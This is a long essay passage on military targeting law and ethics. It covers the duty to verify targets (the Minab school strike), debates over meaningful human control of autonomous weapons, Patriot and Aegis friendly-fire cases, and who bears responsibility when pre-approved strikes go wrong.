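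New Zealand's manual lists some of the factors that decide the second question, including the reconnaissance available, the completeness of the information already held, and the risk to troops who would have to collect more. In the launcher case, if a second drone is 20 minutes away and the target will leave in two, the commander may act on what the operator can see. Lack of time doesn't justify doing the same with a building that will still be there next week. The law therefore allows more doubt about the launcher than about the building, even though there is much more information on file about the building.

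Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, putting a target on an approved list doesn't complete the duty to verify it, and the British manual requires constant review of target lists in the light of new information. Voss (2025), in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, adds that a reasonable decision depends on a fair evaluation of the evidence, including the quality of the sources, the remaining uncertainty and other possible explanations. A label such as "naval facility" doesn't include any of this information.

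### The law and the Minab strike

In *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), Joseph Orenstein, a retired US Army lawyer, applies these rules to the strike on the Minab school and separates two possible violations. First, the strike was on its face a breach of distinction because it hit a civilian object, though American practice softens this where the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed that the target was lawful. Second, the failure to check the building's current use was a violation whatever the officers believed.

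He argues that the checking was inadequate because it would have been easy to do properly. The building couldn't move, American forces could observe the site, and unclassified satellite images showed that it had changed. He finds it hard to reconcile the use of data that was years out of date with doing everything feasible. He also notes that the later safeguards would have seemed to work, because they depended on the same wrong label. A lawyer who reviewed the file would have seen a military building, and an estimate of civilian harm might have come out low.

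His case doesn't depend on the view that commanders must judge close to the strike. Those who think commanders may judge early still expect the early judgement to be reasonable, and an old label isn't a reasonable basis for striking a fixed building in a town. Those who want a later judgement would add that a building's status depends on the circumstances at the time, so an old classification could never have settled it. Both views lead to the same conclusion, which suggests that the best legal criticism of Minab is the simplest one, that the strike relied on an old label.

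Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* warns against attributing the error to people alone, since targeting software shapes the information they see. The software's influence may help explain the error, but it doesn't excuse a failure to check. Orenstein holds that commanders can't hand the duty to verify to an algorithm, a stricter view than Sari's. The two needn't disagree about Minab, because nobody has suggested that a machine had reliably verified the school.

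The readings differ over the later missiles. Orenstein reports that three missiles hit the compound in rapid succession, and that the second struck a room where the principal had gathered surviving pupils. If the three missiles were one attack on one approved target, a single judgement covered them, and the duty to suspend arose only if someone able to stop the later missiles learned what the first had hit. If each was a separate attack, each needed its own judgement, though the judgement might have been the same each time. Orenstein leaves open whether anyone knew what the first missile had hit, but says that pre-programmed follow-up strikes with no human reassessment would raise a separate, serious concern.

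The ICRC argues that an attacker using autonomous weapons can't use the choice of weapon to excuse skipping a precaution that another feasible weapon would have allowed. The same reasoning is useful for a Tomahawk aimed at a chosen building, though it isn't an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. If a commander could have used an aircraft whose crew would see the playground, the missile's lack of a crew is not a sufficient excuse. It is uncertain whether an aircraft was feasible on the first morning of the war, when Iranian air defences were still working. Checking the file beforehand was much easier and put no crew in danger.

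For a commander who skips a feasible recheck, the legal position depends less on luck than people tend to assume:

| | The target turns out to be military | The target turns out to be a school |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The commander did the feasible recheck | No breach | No breach of the duty to verify; lawyers disagree about distinction |
| The commander skipped it | Breach of the duty to verify, which probably nobody will investigate | Breach of the duty to verify, and the defence of reasonable belief is weak |

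A commander who skips rechecks on 300 old files in towns has therefore probably broken the law many times before any missile hits the wrong building. To defend the decision, the commander would have to show that rechecks weren't feasible for lack of analysts, time or access to the sites. Wanting to get through the strike list quickly isn't enough by itself, although military urgency counts in deciding what is feasible. Orenstein wrote in March 2026, before CNN reported that senior officers had been warned that the intelligence was old. If that report is right, the defence is weaker still, because those officers had information that their files needed checking.

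## Is advance approval enough human control over an autonomous weapon?

Since 2013, when the campaign group Article 36 began circulating papers calling for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, diplomats have used that phrase to argue about how late a person must judge a strike. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, credit the phrase's success partly to its ambiguity. Almost any government can agree that people should control weapons if it doesn't have to say what that involves. The hard case is a commander who approves a category of target, launches a weapon to look for it and has no further part in what happens. Some writers think this commander and the staff who prepared the mission have together controlled the result, while others think nobody has.

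### A pilot who decides very little

People who think advance approval is enough often start with how little the person at the trigger decides today. In the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, a post on the organisation's blog that doesn't state its policy, Ekelhof follows an F-16 pilot on a routine planned strike against a military compound. It is night, with thick cloud and heavy rain. Before take-off the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim points, a recommendation to use satellite-guided bombs, and an estimate that the risk to civilians is low. The pilot then goes through the usual six steps:

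- Find: the pilot flies to the area, using coordinates already in the aircraft's computer.
- Fix: the pilot can't see the compound, and relies on the aircraft's systems and on the staff who approved the target.
- Track: there is almost nothing to do, because the compound doesn't move.
- Target: the pilot loads the coordinates, and often needs no further permission because the risk to civilians is low.
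- Engage: the pilot presses the release switch when the computer indicates the right moment.
- Assess: the pilot reports back, and other people have to find out what the bombs did.

The F-16 pilot neither gathers intelligence about the target nor does any legal analysis. The NGO Article 36 holds that pressing a button on a computer's cue, without understanding the situation, isn't real human control. The pilot may fail that test, even though nobody calls the F-16 an autonomous weapon. Ekelhof argues that control is spread over the analysts, lawyers, weapons specialists and commanders who dealt with the compound earlier, so we should ask whether the whole organisation controls its critical decisions, rather than whether the pilot does.

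In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof estimates that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of the work of targeting. Software that sorts intelligence could therefore reduce human control long before anyone launches a weapon, though it could also increase control by giving people a better picture.

The example does show that having a person at the trigger proves very little about human control. It also fits the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, where many people shared control and the crew, who came last, had no way to notice the mistake.

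More importantly, somebody had examined that particular compound, and the pilot had little left to decide because others had already made the decision about it. This was individual approval, so we can't infer from it what happens when the approval covers a category and nobody has seen the object.

### The point of no return

Mark Roorda, a Dutch researcher, argues in *NATO's Targeting Process* (2015) that the law of war requires people to use weapons in ways whose effects are lawful, but has no rule that a weapon must itself be able to tell a soldier from a civilian. Every use of force reaches a point after which nobody can influence its effects, and Roorda wants scrutiny to focus on that point. For a sniper, it comes when the sniper pulls the trigger. For a cruise missile that operators can redirect, it comes some time into the flight. For a platform that searches an area for enemy tanks,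 it comes at launch, perhaps hours before the platform fires at anything.

The person who lets events pass that point has to consider the current situation, how the weapon will behave, how the situation might change before impact, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the law and the orders require. If the answers aren't good enough, that person can shrink the search area, shorten the time, name more specific targets or call the attack off. Roorda concludes that the idea of meaningful human control adds nothing to existing law. He also notes that, paradoxically, a commander may restrict a sophisticated weapon more tightly than a crude one, because it is harder to predict what millions of lines of code will do.

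He cites NATO's six-phase targeting cycle as evidence that people do this work long before launch. The table applies the phases to Ekelhof's compound and to Roorda's tank-hunting platform.

| Phase | Satellite-guided bombs on a compound | Platform that hunts tanks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Goals | The commander says what the campaign should achieve | The same |
| 2. Target development | Analysts study this compound | Analysts describe a type of tank |
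| 3. Choice of weapon | Specialists estimate the harm around this compound | Specialists estimate how often the software errs in such an area |
| 4. Assignment | The commander approves a strike on the compound | The commander approves a search |
| 5. Execution | The pilot releases the bombs | An operator launches the platform, which later picks out tanks |
| 6. Assessment | Analysts check the compound | Analysts first have to find out what it hit |

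The two columns differ from phase 2 onwards, and Roorda's own description of NATO practice makes this difference a problem for his argument. When NATO forces come across a vehicle that commanders have approved only as part of a category, staff still have to collect more information about it, and an officer with the right authority has to approve the attack. A weapon that fires on its own skips that step, so NATO's process isn't evidence that the step is unnecessary. Roorda could reply that a careful commander does the same work at launch, by choosing a place where the extra information wouldn't change anything. This reply works for some places, and the disagreement is mostly about which ones.

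Two Dutch advisory councils, one on international affairs and one on international law, took a similar position in a 2015 joint report to their government. They accepted that a person might be unable to stop an autonomous weapon after launch. People would still be in the "wider loop", because they would choose the aim, the weapon and the kinds of target, and decide whether to deploy the weapon in the circumstances. On this view, a person has to exercise meaningful control when planning the attack but needn't be there when the weapon fires.

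Larry Lewis came to the question from his work on civilian deaths in Afghanistan. In *Redefining Human Control*, his 2018 study for the Center for Naval Analyses, he argues that diplomats rely too heavily on the person who pulls the trigger. In Afghanistan, people pulled the triggers and still repeatedly misidentified civilians. Lewis would rather build human judgement into the whole process, from planning and intelligence to the final check, and use technology to help people avoid mistakes.

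His evidence shows that a late check by a person isn't sufficient, but it can't show that the person is dispensable, because all of those strikes had one. A record of bad strikes also leaves out those that somebody stopped at the last moment, such as the ones pilots refused to carry out for Talon Anvil, and we have no count of them.

### Which target, where and when

Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, accept that the Dutch approach may work for planned strikes on objects that staff have located beforehand. They object to it for targets of opportunity because, if nobody can restrain a weapon after launch, the state's agents can no longer affect what happens to people the state has a duty to protect. This problem is worst when the weapon loiters for hours, because the conditions that justified the launch may no longer hold by the time it attacks.

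Amoroso and Tamburrini want people to do three jobs that planning alone can't do. They have to catch the weapon's failures before civilians die, remain answerable for what it does, and make the decisions about life and death as moral agents. The pair adapt a scale from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

| Level | Who does what |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack |
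| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, while a person watches and can stop it |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks on goals that people set beforehand |

They would make levels 1 and 2 the default for every weapon and let states agree on exceptions. Planned strikes could move to level 3, because people have already chosen the target and someone only has to confirm that nothing has changed. Systems that shoot down incoming shells and missiles could move to level 4. They rule out level 5, the loosest form of the "wider loop".

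A 2018 paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), quoted in Baker's *Autonomous Weapons and the Epistemology of Targeting*, compares ordinary and autonomous weapons. Someone who fires an ordinary weapon chooses a particular target at a particular place and time, such as an armoured vehicle now at a street corner, whereas someone who activates an autonomous weapon knows only that it will attack vehicles with a certain technical signature, somewhere in an area measured in square kilometres, at some time in the next few hours. The ICRC thought one could argue from this that the user isn't applying any intention to each attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini report that in 2019 the ICRC also criticised the "wider loop" by name, saying that it doesn't capture the human control that the law requires.

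Article 36 likewise defines its concern by what planners leave open, namely the specific time and place of each use of force. It objects that the victim no longer gets any consideration in real time and becomes an input to a process that people fixed earlier. Commanders have a duty to go on exercising discretion, in its view, and may not sign that discretion away to an algorithm. (They may also choose to spare someone who fits the description, and the value of that mercy is a question of its own.)

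Deane-Peter Baker, an ethicist at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, thinks these critics hold autonomous weapons to a standard that armed forces have never applied to other weapons. For example, a helicopter crew that briefly hears a submarine may drop a Mk 46 homing torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, which searches for a submarine and attacks whichever one it finds. If there are two enemy submarines and it hits the one that the crew hadn't heard, nobody says that the crew lacked intention. Artillery crews who return fire don't know whom they will kill around the enemy guns either. Baker adds that a searching weapon could be more selective than a barrage over the same ground.

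Baker is right that a user may lawfully launch a weapon without knowing which target it will hit. But the torpedo example works because hardly anything else in the sea sounds like a submarine, and an enemy submarine is a lawful target wherever it is. Knowing which submarine the torpedo will hit wouldn't change the crew's decision to fire. In a street, the decision to attack a man with a rifle depends on whether he is a fighter, a guard or a farmer.

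I think approving a category of targets in advance can amount to control only if nothing the commander doesn't know could change the decision to attack. Both sides of the debate can nearly accept this, but they disagree about how often a commander is justified in being that sure.

### A bunker, a mine and a town

A weapon that flies to the coordinates of a fixed bunker isn't autonomous, since a person chose the target, and hardly anyone objects to it. Ekelhof can point to the analysts who studied the bunker. Amoroso and Tamburrini would also want a person to confirm shortly before the strike that nothing relevant has changed. The F-16 pilot couldn't do that through cloud, although someone at headquarters with a recent image perhaps could. The school at Minab shows why this check matters even for a fixed target, since the building had been individually approved under the wrong label.

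Laying a naval mine is a very old form of category approval. The crew may never learn which ship the mine sinks, and they can't stop the attack once the mine is in the water unless it has a remote control. As with land mines, states accepted this on conditions. The 1907 Hague Convention on mines requires anchored mines to become harmless if they break loose, and requires governments to warn shipping of the danger. So the law has never required the user to know which target will be hit, where and when. This is a strong precedent for Roorda and Baker's position.

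Naval mines are a less comfortable precedent for advance approval once we consider what could change after they are laid. Suppose a navy mines the entrance to an enemy naval base on 1 June, having established that only warships use the channel. On 20 June the two governments sign a ceasefire. Every ship in the channel then stops being a lawful target, but the mines can't detect this because a ship's noise and magnetic field are the same in peace as in war. The navy can deal with this by fitting a timer or an off switch. Without either, the mines will stay armed under the original approval after the ceasefire, however carefully the staff studied the channel.

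The third case is a group of small armed drones that search a town for armed men. Suppose that the town has 8,000 people, of whom 40 are fighters. The software recognises 95 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, and the drones see each person once. They flag 38 fighters and about 80 civilians. What happens then depends on who looks at the images:

| Check after the software flags someone | Fighters attacked | Civilians attacked | Civilian share |
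| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38 | 80 | 68% |
| A careful operator, who rejects 9 in 10 of the civilians and 1 in 20 of the fighters | 36 | 8 | 18% |
| A hurried operator, who rejects 1 in 5 of the civilians | 38 | 64 | 63% |

More thought at launch cannot make the plan in the top row lawful. A commander who did the arithmetic beforehand would see this, so Roorda would presumably forbid this launch too. Careful late judgement helps a great deal but still leaves eight civilians under attack, which is probably reason enough not to run the operation at all. The bottom row supports Lewis and Ekelhof, since an operator who glances at each image for a few seconds technically meets level 3 but saves very few people.

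Britain met a milder version of this problem with Brimstone, an air-launched missile that could search for vehicles by itself within a box marked out by the crew. The original version worked only this way, which the rules of engagement in Afghanistan didn't allow. In 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently requested a laser-guided version so that the crew could pick the target. Although the British military had good reason to want the weapon, it judged that approving a category of target wasn't enough among civilians.

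A force might make the town more like the sea by clearing it of civilians, and limits on area and time work partly in this way. The campaign group Article 36 worries that once a force has declared a zone empty, anyone still inside has to show that they aren't a target, although the law puts the burden on the attacker. The free-fire zones of Vietnam went wrong in this way even though soldiers, not autonomous weapons, did the shooting.

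### Patriot and Aegis

For decades, air defence crews have used weapons that apply rules written beforehand. Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, links a ship's radar, computers and missiles. The crew can enter "doctrine statements", if-then rules about features such as an object's speed, height, course and distance, and the captain decides which to switch on. The settings range from people carrying out each step themselves to the ship firing at anything that meets the active rules unless somebody stops it. Patriot software sorts the objects its radar detects into types, such as aircraft, ballistic missiles and missiles that home in on radars, mostly by how they move. An operator has to order the launch in semi-automatic mode but can only prevent it in automatic mode.

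This is category approval with a supervisor, or level 4 on the scale. Ekelhof leaves such systems out of the analysis because, in Ekelhof's view, self-defence doesn't involve an elaborate targeting process. That reflects the doctrine fairly, but it excludes the weapons with the longest record of carrying out decisions that people made in advance.

Patriot did well against Iraqi ballistic missiles in 2003. It also fired on friendly aircraft:

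- On the night of 22 to 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both of its crew. The software had classified the jet as a missile coming for the radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, its link to the wider air defence network wasn't working, and the Tornado's electronic identification signal had probably failed.
- On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot took it for an enemy radar and fired a missile at it. Nobody died.
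- On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The system had reported a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an order to bring the launchers to "ready" reached a battery in automatic mode, and with the launchers ready the system fired.

British investigators traced the loss of the Tornado largely to decisions that people had made before the war. The criteria for recognising radar-seeking missiles were too broad, and the rules let a crew fire in self-defence at a target classified that way. The crew's training had concentrated on generic threats and covered false alarms too little. Better deliberation beforehand could have corrected all of this, which supports the case for human control over the whole process.

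The opposing camp can cite the same events. Amoroso and Tamburrini call them a tragic example of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own doubts. In a 2005 review, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that crews had learned to trust the software and that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace full of friendly aircraft. People were in the loop when the Tornado was shot down, but the software had already classified the aircraft for them, and they had only a minute to overrule it.

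The board counted about 41,000 coalition flights, while Patriot batteries engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the system had mistaken just one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been for friendly aircraft. Someone who tested the software before the war and found it right 9,999 times in 10,000 might well have approved it without asking how many friendly aircraft would fly past. An advance rule can therefore be accurate and still be unsuitable for the conditions in which crews apply it.

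Leaving the decision to people at the last moment does not rule out fatal mistakes, even when they have accurate information. In July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Crew members, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the data on their screens correctly showed it climbing. The captain then gave the order to fire.

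A force can more easily write rules about a radar track's speed and height, which are numbers, than about how to weigh lives.

### Recording moral preferences in advance

Jasper van der Waa and colleagues tested whether people could hand a machine their moral preferences beforehand and still feel in control. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2021) reports the experiment, which concerned medicine instead of weapons. A small group of health professionals did a simulated triage task in which there were too few places to treat every patient as the guidelines required. The researchers had recorded the participants' preferences about whom to put first, so that the software could apply them. The participants worked with the software in three ways:

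- The software advised, and the participant decided about every patient.
- The participant and the software divided the patients between them.
- The software decided, while the participant supervised and could overrule it.

The professionals found the task believable. They felt in control of whether the team acted morally when they could see the consequences quickly, but felt less control and less responsibility when the consequences appeared much later. They hardly used the software's explanations of its choices during the task, though they called them useful afterwards. The researchers suggest time pressure or too much trust in the software as reasons.

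The experiment is weak evidence about war because the group was small, nobody died, and a doctor wants patients to live, whereas a commander wants to kill some of the people involved. It also measured how much control people felt, which can differ from how much they had. Someone may feel cut off from the result even when the machine follows their recorded preferences perfectly, and a Patriot operator may feel in charge while approving whatever appears on the screen.

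Still, the finding about delay applies directly to advance approval, which by definition puts time between a decision and its consequences. If people feel less responsible for consequences that arrive late, a commander who records preferences on Monday for a search on Friday may take less care over them than the plan requires. One remedy would be to show participants the likely results before they commit, for instance by running their preferences on fifty invented cases and asking whether they stand by each outcome. Kate Devitt's proposed advance control directive, in which a commander authorises and answers for a system's future actions, would address responsibility more directly.

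### Where policy stands

The United States doesn't use the phrase "meaningful human control". The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* instead requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force, as the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz explained to Breaking Defense when the department revised the directive in January 2023. The standard doesn't specify when they must exercise this judgement, so a commander may in principle do so at launch. The directive also requires people who authorise or operate such weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) presents this duty as one the revision kept.

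Three senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The directive exempts several kinds, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. The automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis fit this description. The review adds another layer of advance deliberation, in which officials judge a type of weapon and its intended use, perhaps years before a commander judges a particular launch.

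The directive is now changing. The White House memorandum that ordered the update set a 90-day deadline, which passed on 3 September 2026, and requires a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, calls this the directive's first fixed revision cycle and argues that the software linking sensors, analysts and weapons should itself count as a weapon system. Eight years earlier, Ekelhof had made the related point that the debate should cover autonomous targeting as well as autonomous weapons.

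The update's treatment of category approval matters because, as Just Security noted in July, some weapons able to run fully autonomously are in service as semi-autonomous ones by policy alone. A person chooses their targets because an order requires it, and a new order could change that without any change to the weapon. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon as pushing for a more permissive approach. Early in 2026 it demanded that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, and it took coercive measures against Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. Lawyers disagree about whether launching a searching weapon near civilians is lawful, so the phrase "any lawful use" does little to clarify which uses are allowed.

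International talks have moved more slowly. On 21 November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, agreed at a conference in Geneva to start working on rules. The aim is to regulate autonomous weapons by 2028, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). In *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, Ziegler (2026) is less impressed, because the 128 parties couldn't agree on a mandate to negotiate anything legally binding.

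A majority of the parties wanted a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the conference, about three-quarters of the parties if all 98 states belong to the treaty. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a text.

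The drafters could agree to require human control and still settle very little, because the United States might consider this requirement met when a commander launches a weapon with due care, while Amoroso and Tamburrini would want someone to approve each target. To resolve this, the drafters would have to specify whether approving a category of targets is enough, for which kinds of target, and in what surroundings. The Red Cross's recommended limits on targets and places would allow Roorda's tank hunter in an empty desert and forbid the drones over the town.

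## Who is responsible when a pre-approved strike goes wrong?

Governments argue about control over weapons partly because they want someone to answer for a strike that kills the wrong people. Most philosophers roughly agree that people deserve blame for a harm if they knew or should have known what they were doing, could have acted differently, and were not forced. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Kate Devitt (2023) gives similar conditions for commanders: they must decide freely, understand the circumstances, and be able to carry out what they intend.

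Take the strike on the launcher at 14:09, which killed a boy the drone's camera couldn't see.

| Person | What they knew | What they could have done | Pressure on them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner, the day before | This type of launcher is lawful; nothing about this road | Set stricter conditions | An ordinary deadline |
| Commander who approved, the day before | How much the launcher mattered | Refused, or required a second camera | Superiors who want results |
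| Operator, at 14:08 | The vehicle and an apparently empty road | Held fire and let the launcher go | Orders, and two minutes left |

If nobody had any reason to expect a child there, nobody deserves blame, however terrible the result. But suppose the planner knows that this camera often misses people standing close behind a vehicle and doesn't mention it. The operator notices the poor angle but assumes the planners allowed for it. At 14:08 the operator, who alone controls the strike, doesn't know what the planner knows about the camera. Both are at fault, but neither meets all the conditions for blame at the moment of the killing. Advance approval makes this more common because it divides work that one person would otherwise do in one sitting.

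Coercion excuses less than people expect. A soldier who refuses an order may face punishment, but an officer who signs a target list because the war starts tomorrow is under time pressure, which isn't duress in the usual sense. Devitt requires more for a decision to count as free, and thinks commanders who simply defer to a machine have abdicated their duty as moral agents.

### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

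A driver who is too drunk to steer can't avoid the cyclist in front of him, but hardly anyone excuses him, because he could have stayed sober. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for the idea that blame for an act can rest on an earlier choice that took away the knowledge or control the person needed later. The idea is at least as old as Aristotle, who mentions a law that doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk.

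Blame for harm done in ignorance can also depend on something the person failed to do earlier. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the American philosopher Holly Smith describes a doctor who harms a premature baby with a treatment that a recent journal article had shown to be dangerous. He means well when he treats the baby, so any blame has to start from his failure to read the article. An officer who approves an old target file without checking it is in much the same position.

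Tracing seems to suit advance approval better than it suits drunk driving, because an approver intends that somebody will fire, whereas a driver doesn't intend to crash when he drinks. But tracing can fail in at least two ways.

One problem is that the earlier choice may be too remote from the harm. In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), Manuel Vargas imagines Jeff, who decides at fifteen to become a jerk because jerks seem to do well with girls. The plan works, and years later, as a manager, he lays off his staff with casual cruelty. He no longer notices his cruelty, and at fifteen he couldn't have foreseen the layoffs, so it's hard to find a moment when he had both the choice and the knowledge.

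John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in *The Triumph of Tracing* (2009) that Jeff didn't need to foresee those particular layoffs, only that a jerk would treat some people badly. The main question is how precisely a person must foresee a harm to deserve blame for it.

For target lists, it matters greatly whether responsibility requires foreseeing the particular mistake or only that kind of mistake. Suppose a commander approves 300 old files on buildings in towns, each with an independent 2 percent chance of being wrong. After a mistaken strike, the commander can honestly say there was no particular reason to suspect that file. But the chance that all 300 files are right is 0.98^300, or about 0.2 percent, so the commander could foresee that at least one was almost certainly wrong. Fischer and Tognazzini seem right that foreseeing the general kind of outcome is enough. Otherwise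 anyone could escape blame by approving targets in bulk.

The other breakdown is harder to repair because tracing follows one person's choices back through that person's life, but an approval passes through many people. If officers change posts every two or three years, a seven-year-old file has had about three owners. One may have entered a label that was correct at the time, the next may have seen no reason to doubt it, and the last may have inherited thousands of files in the week before a war. If all of those choices were reasonable, tracing leads to nobody we can blame, even though the group failed to keep its records accurate.

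### Signing for a machine's future actions

Devitt, an Australian philosopher and cognitive scientist, wants to make the early choice so well informed that blame can rest on it securely. Her main worry is autonomous systems that work faster than people can follow, or so slowly that nobody can keep paying attention. In either case a person watching live contributes little. She proposes that commanders do their deliberating beforehand and record it in an "advance control directive". From her description, the process would go roughly like this:

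1. The commander works with the system for a long time, in development, exercises and trials, until its behaviour holds few surprises.
2. A team of lawyers, simulation specialists, decision scientists, engineers and experienced officers builds scenarios. Simulators slow down events that would take milliseconds and speed up voyages that would take weeks, so that the commander can experience both at human pace.
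3. In each scenario the commander decides what the system should do, what should trigger it, and what it must leave alone.
4. The commander signs the directive.
5. Out of contact, the system compares what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive, acts within its limits and keeps a record.
6. Reviewers later compare the record with the directive, and the commander answers for the result.

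The directive would describe the system and its weak points, the terrain and weather it suits, the missions it covers, and the relevant law. It would also set out the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and divide responsibility between the manufacturer, the commander and any troops nearby. This division matters in the launcher case because someone would have to write down who was responsible for the camera's blind spot.

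Devitt holds commanders responsible for what a system fails to do, as well as for what it does. She asks, for example, whether an autonomous vessel on a secret mission should reveal itself to help a stranded boat. A commander who never considered this would still have made the choice by default.

Some of her examples are mild, such as robots that search collapsed tunnels for miners, torpedoes sent to disable a ship, and software that defends a network. She argues that a state that considers an autonomous weapon justified in a particular case should have such a directive to explain why, but she doesn't argue that these weapons are justified. She also leaves open whether they can ever be predictable enough.

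### What happened to the medical version

Devitt takes as a model the advance care directive, a document in which people say what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Such directives appeared in the 1970s, mostly to let patients refuse treatments such as feeding tubes and resuscitation near the end of life. They show that the law can let an earlier decision govern what others do later, even when a life depends on it.

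Devitt says that advance care directives have a poor record, citing Morrison (2020) for "a wealth of evidence" that they fail to connect with the outcomes that matter, although they have had some use for people with dementia and for elderly New Yorkers during the Covid pandemic. Choices near death aren't logical or linear, and they change quickly as the patient's condition changes. Conversations beforehand are seldom detailed enough to cover the combinations of illness and treatment that arise. Devitt advises anyone planning to send autonomous systems into confusing conflicts to take these problems seriously.

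In their essay *Enough* (2004), Angela Fagerlin and Carl Schneider explained step by step how living wills, one kind of care directive, fail. A living will has to get through every step to work. The right-hand column applies those steps to Devitt's proposal.

| A living will works only if | A control directive works only if |
| --- | --- |
| The person has written one | Nobody can launch the system without one |
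| They know what they would want in an illness they haven't had | The commander knows what to want in a fight that hasn't happened |
| They put it clearly | Engineers can turn it into limits that software applies |
| It reaches the people at the bedside | The current version is on the right machine |
| Those people follow it | The system recognises which situation it is in |

A well-run armed force could do better than a hospital in the first and fourth rows, since it can refuse to launch without the paperwork and can check which version it has loaded. Devitt points out that a machine, unlike a patient, won't change its mind or depart from the agreed actions. The second row is about as hard for a commander as for a patient, and the last may be harder. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that identifies an enemy truck with 95 percent confidence when the enemy has set out cardboard cut-outs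 of wheels to fool it. The system would be following the directive in a situation the directive doesn't cover.

Some of the medical evidence is more encouraging. *Advance Directives and Outcomes of Surrogate Decision Making before Death* (Maria Silveira and colleagues, 2010) studied Americans aged 60 or over who had died. Among patients who had lost the ability to decide and had left a living will, 83 percent of those who asked for limited care and 97 percent of those who asked only for comfort care received what they asked for. Of the ten who wanted everything possible, five got it. Ten people are too few to prove anything, and many of the others would probably have received limited care anyway. Still, a refusal is easier to honour than a request, because it requires people only to stop. If the same holds for weapons, the prohibitions in a control directive will be more dependable than its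 permissions. A machine can obey "never fire within 500 metres of the main road" using only its position and a map, but to obey "fire on launchers" it must recognise a launcher.

### Whose life is it?

Doctors follow a patient's advance directive because she has the right to decide what happens to her own body. A commander who approves a strike in advance decides for other people, who haven't agreed to it and would refuse if asked.

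Devitt considers a version of this objection, that commanders might take the directive less seriously because they aren't risking their own bodies. She replies that they still risk having to answer in court and suffering moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something one believes was wrong. She may well be right about motivation, but her reply doesn't address consent. If a patient dies after a doctor follows a directive, the patient's signature helps to justify what the doctor did. The commander's signature can't justify a truck driver's death to the driver's family, because it shows only who made the decision. The justification has to come from the law and the facts, as it would without the document.

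In medicine, a surrogate, usually a relative, can sign for a patient who is unable to decide, and has to follow the patient's wishes or interests. A commander owes truck drivers care but is not their surrogate.

Other parts of the analogy hold up better. A care directive loses its force if the patient signed it on the basis of misleading or partial information. Devitt argues that, likewise, a commander who saw only selected facts wasn't really deciding and can't bear the full blame. If a contractor shows the commander fifty simulated successes and leaves out six failures, the contractor shares the blame for a seventh failure. Judges also give less weight to wishes a patient mentioned once in passing than to wishes developed over many conversations with doctors. By that test, a commander's approval after two hours in a simulator would carry almost no weight.

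Devitt counts it as an advantage that the machine can't change its mind, but patients alter their directives for good reasons, often because they have learned something from being ill. A commander whose weapon is out of contact can't use what they have learned that day to change its orders. The navy that mined a channel before a ceasefire had the same problem.

So the directive looks more useful as a record than as a contract. It shows who decided, what that person assumed and what the experts told them, and an investigator could compare this with what happened. For most strikes that go wrong, nobody outside the military has such a record.

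### The blank cheque

Even a careful directive leaves cases that nobody foresaw. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for the problem that a machine that learns may do something neither its makers nor its users could predict, so that nobody meets the conditions for blame. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), arguing that for a sufficiently autonomous weapon it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, and pointless to blame the machine, which can't suffer punishment. Because someone must be answerable for deaths in war, he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

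In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but argue that a person can accept the responsibility beforehand, like someone signing a blank cheque. The volunteer needs no causal link to what the weapon does beyond this agreement. Champagne and Tonkens think the volunteer should hold a high office, whose prestige compensates for the risk of having to answer for a machine's unpredictable conduct.

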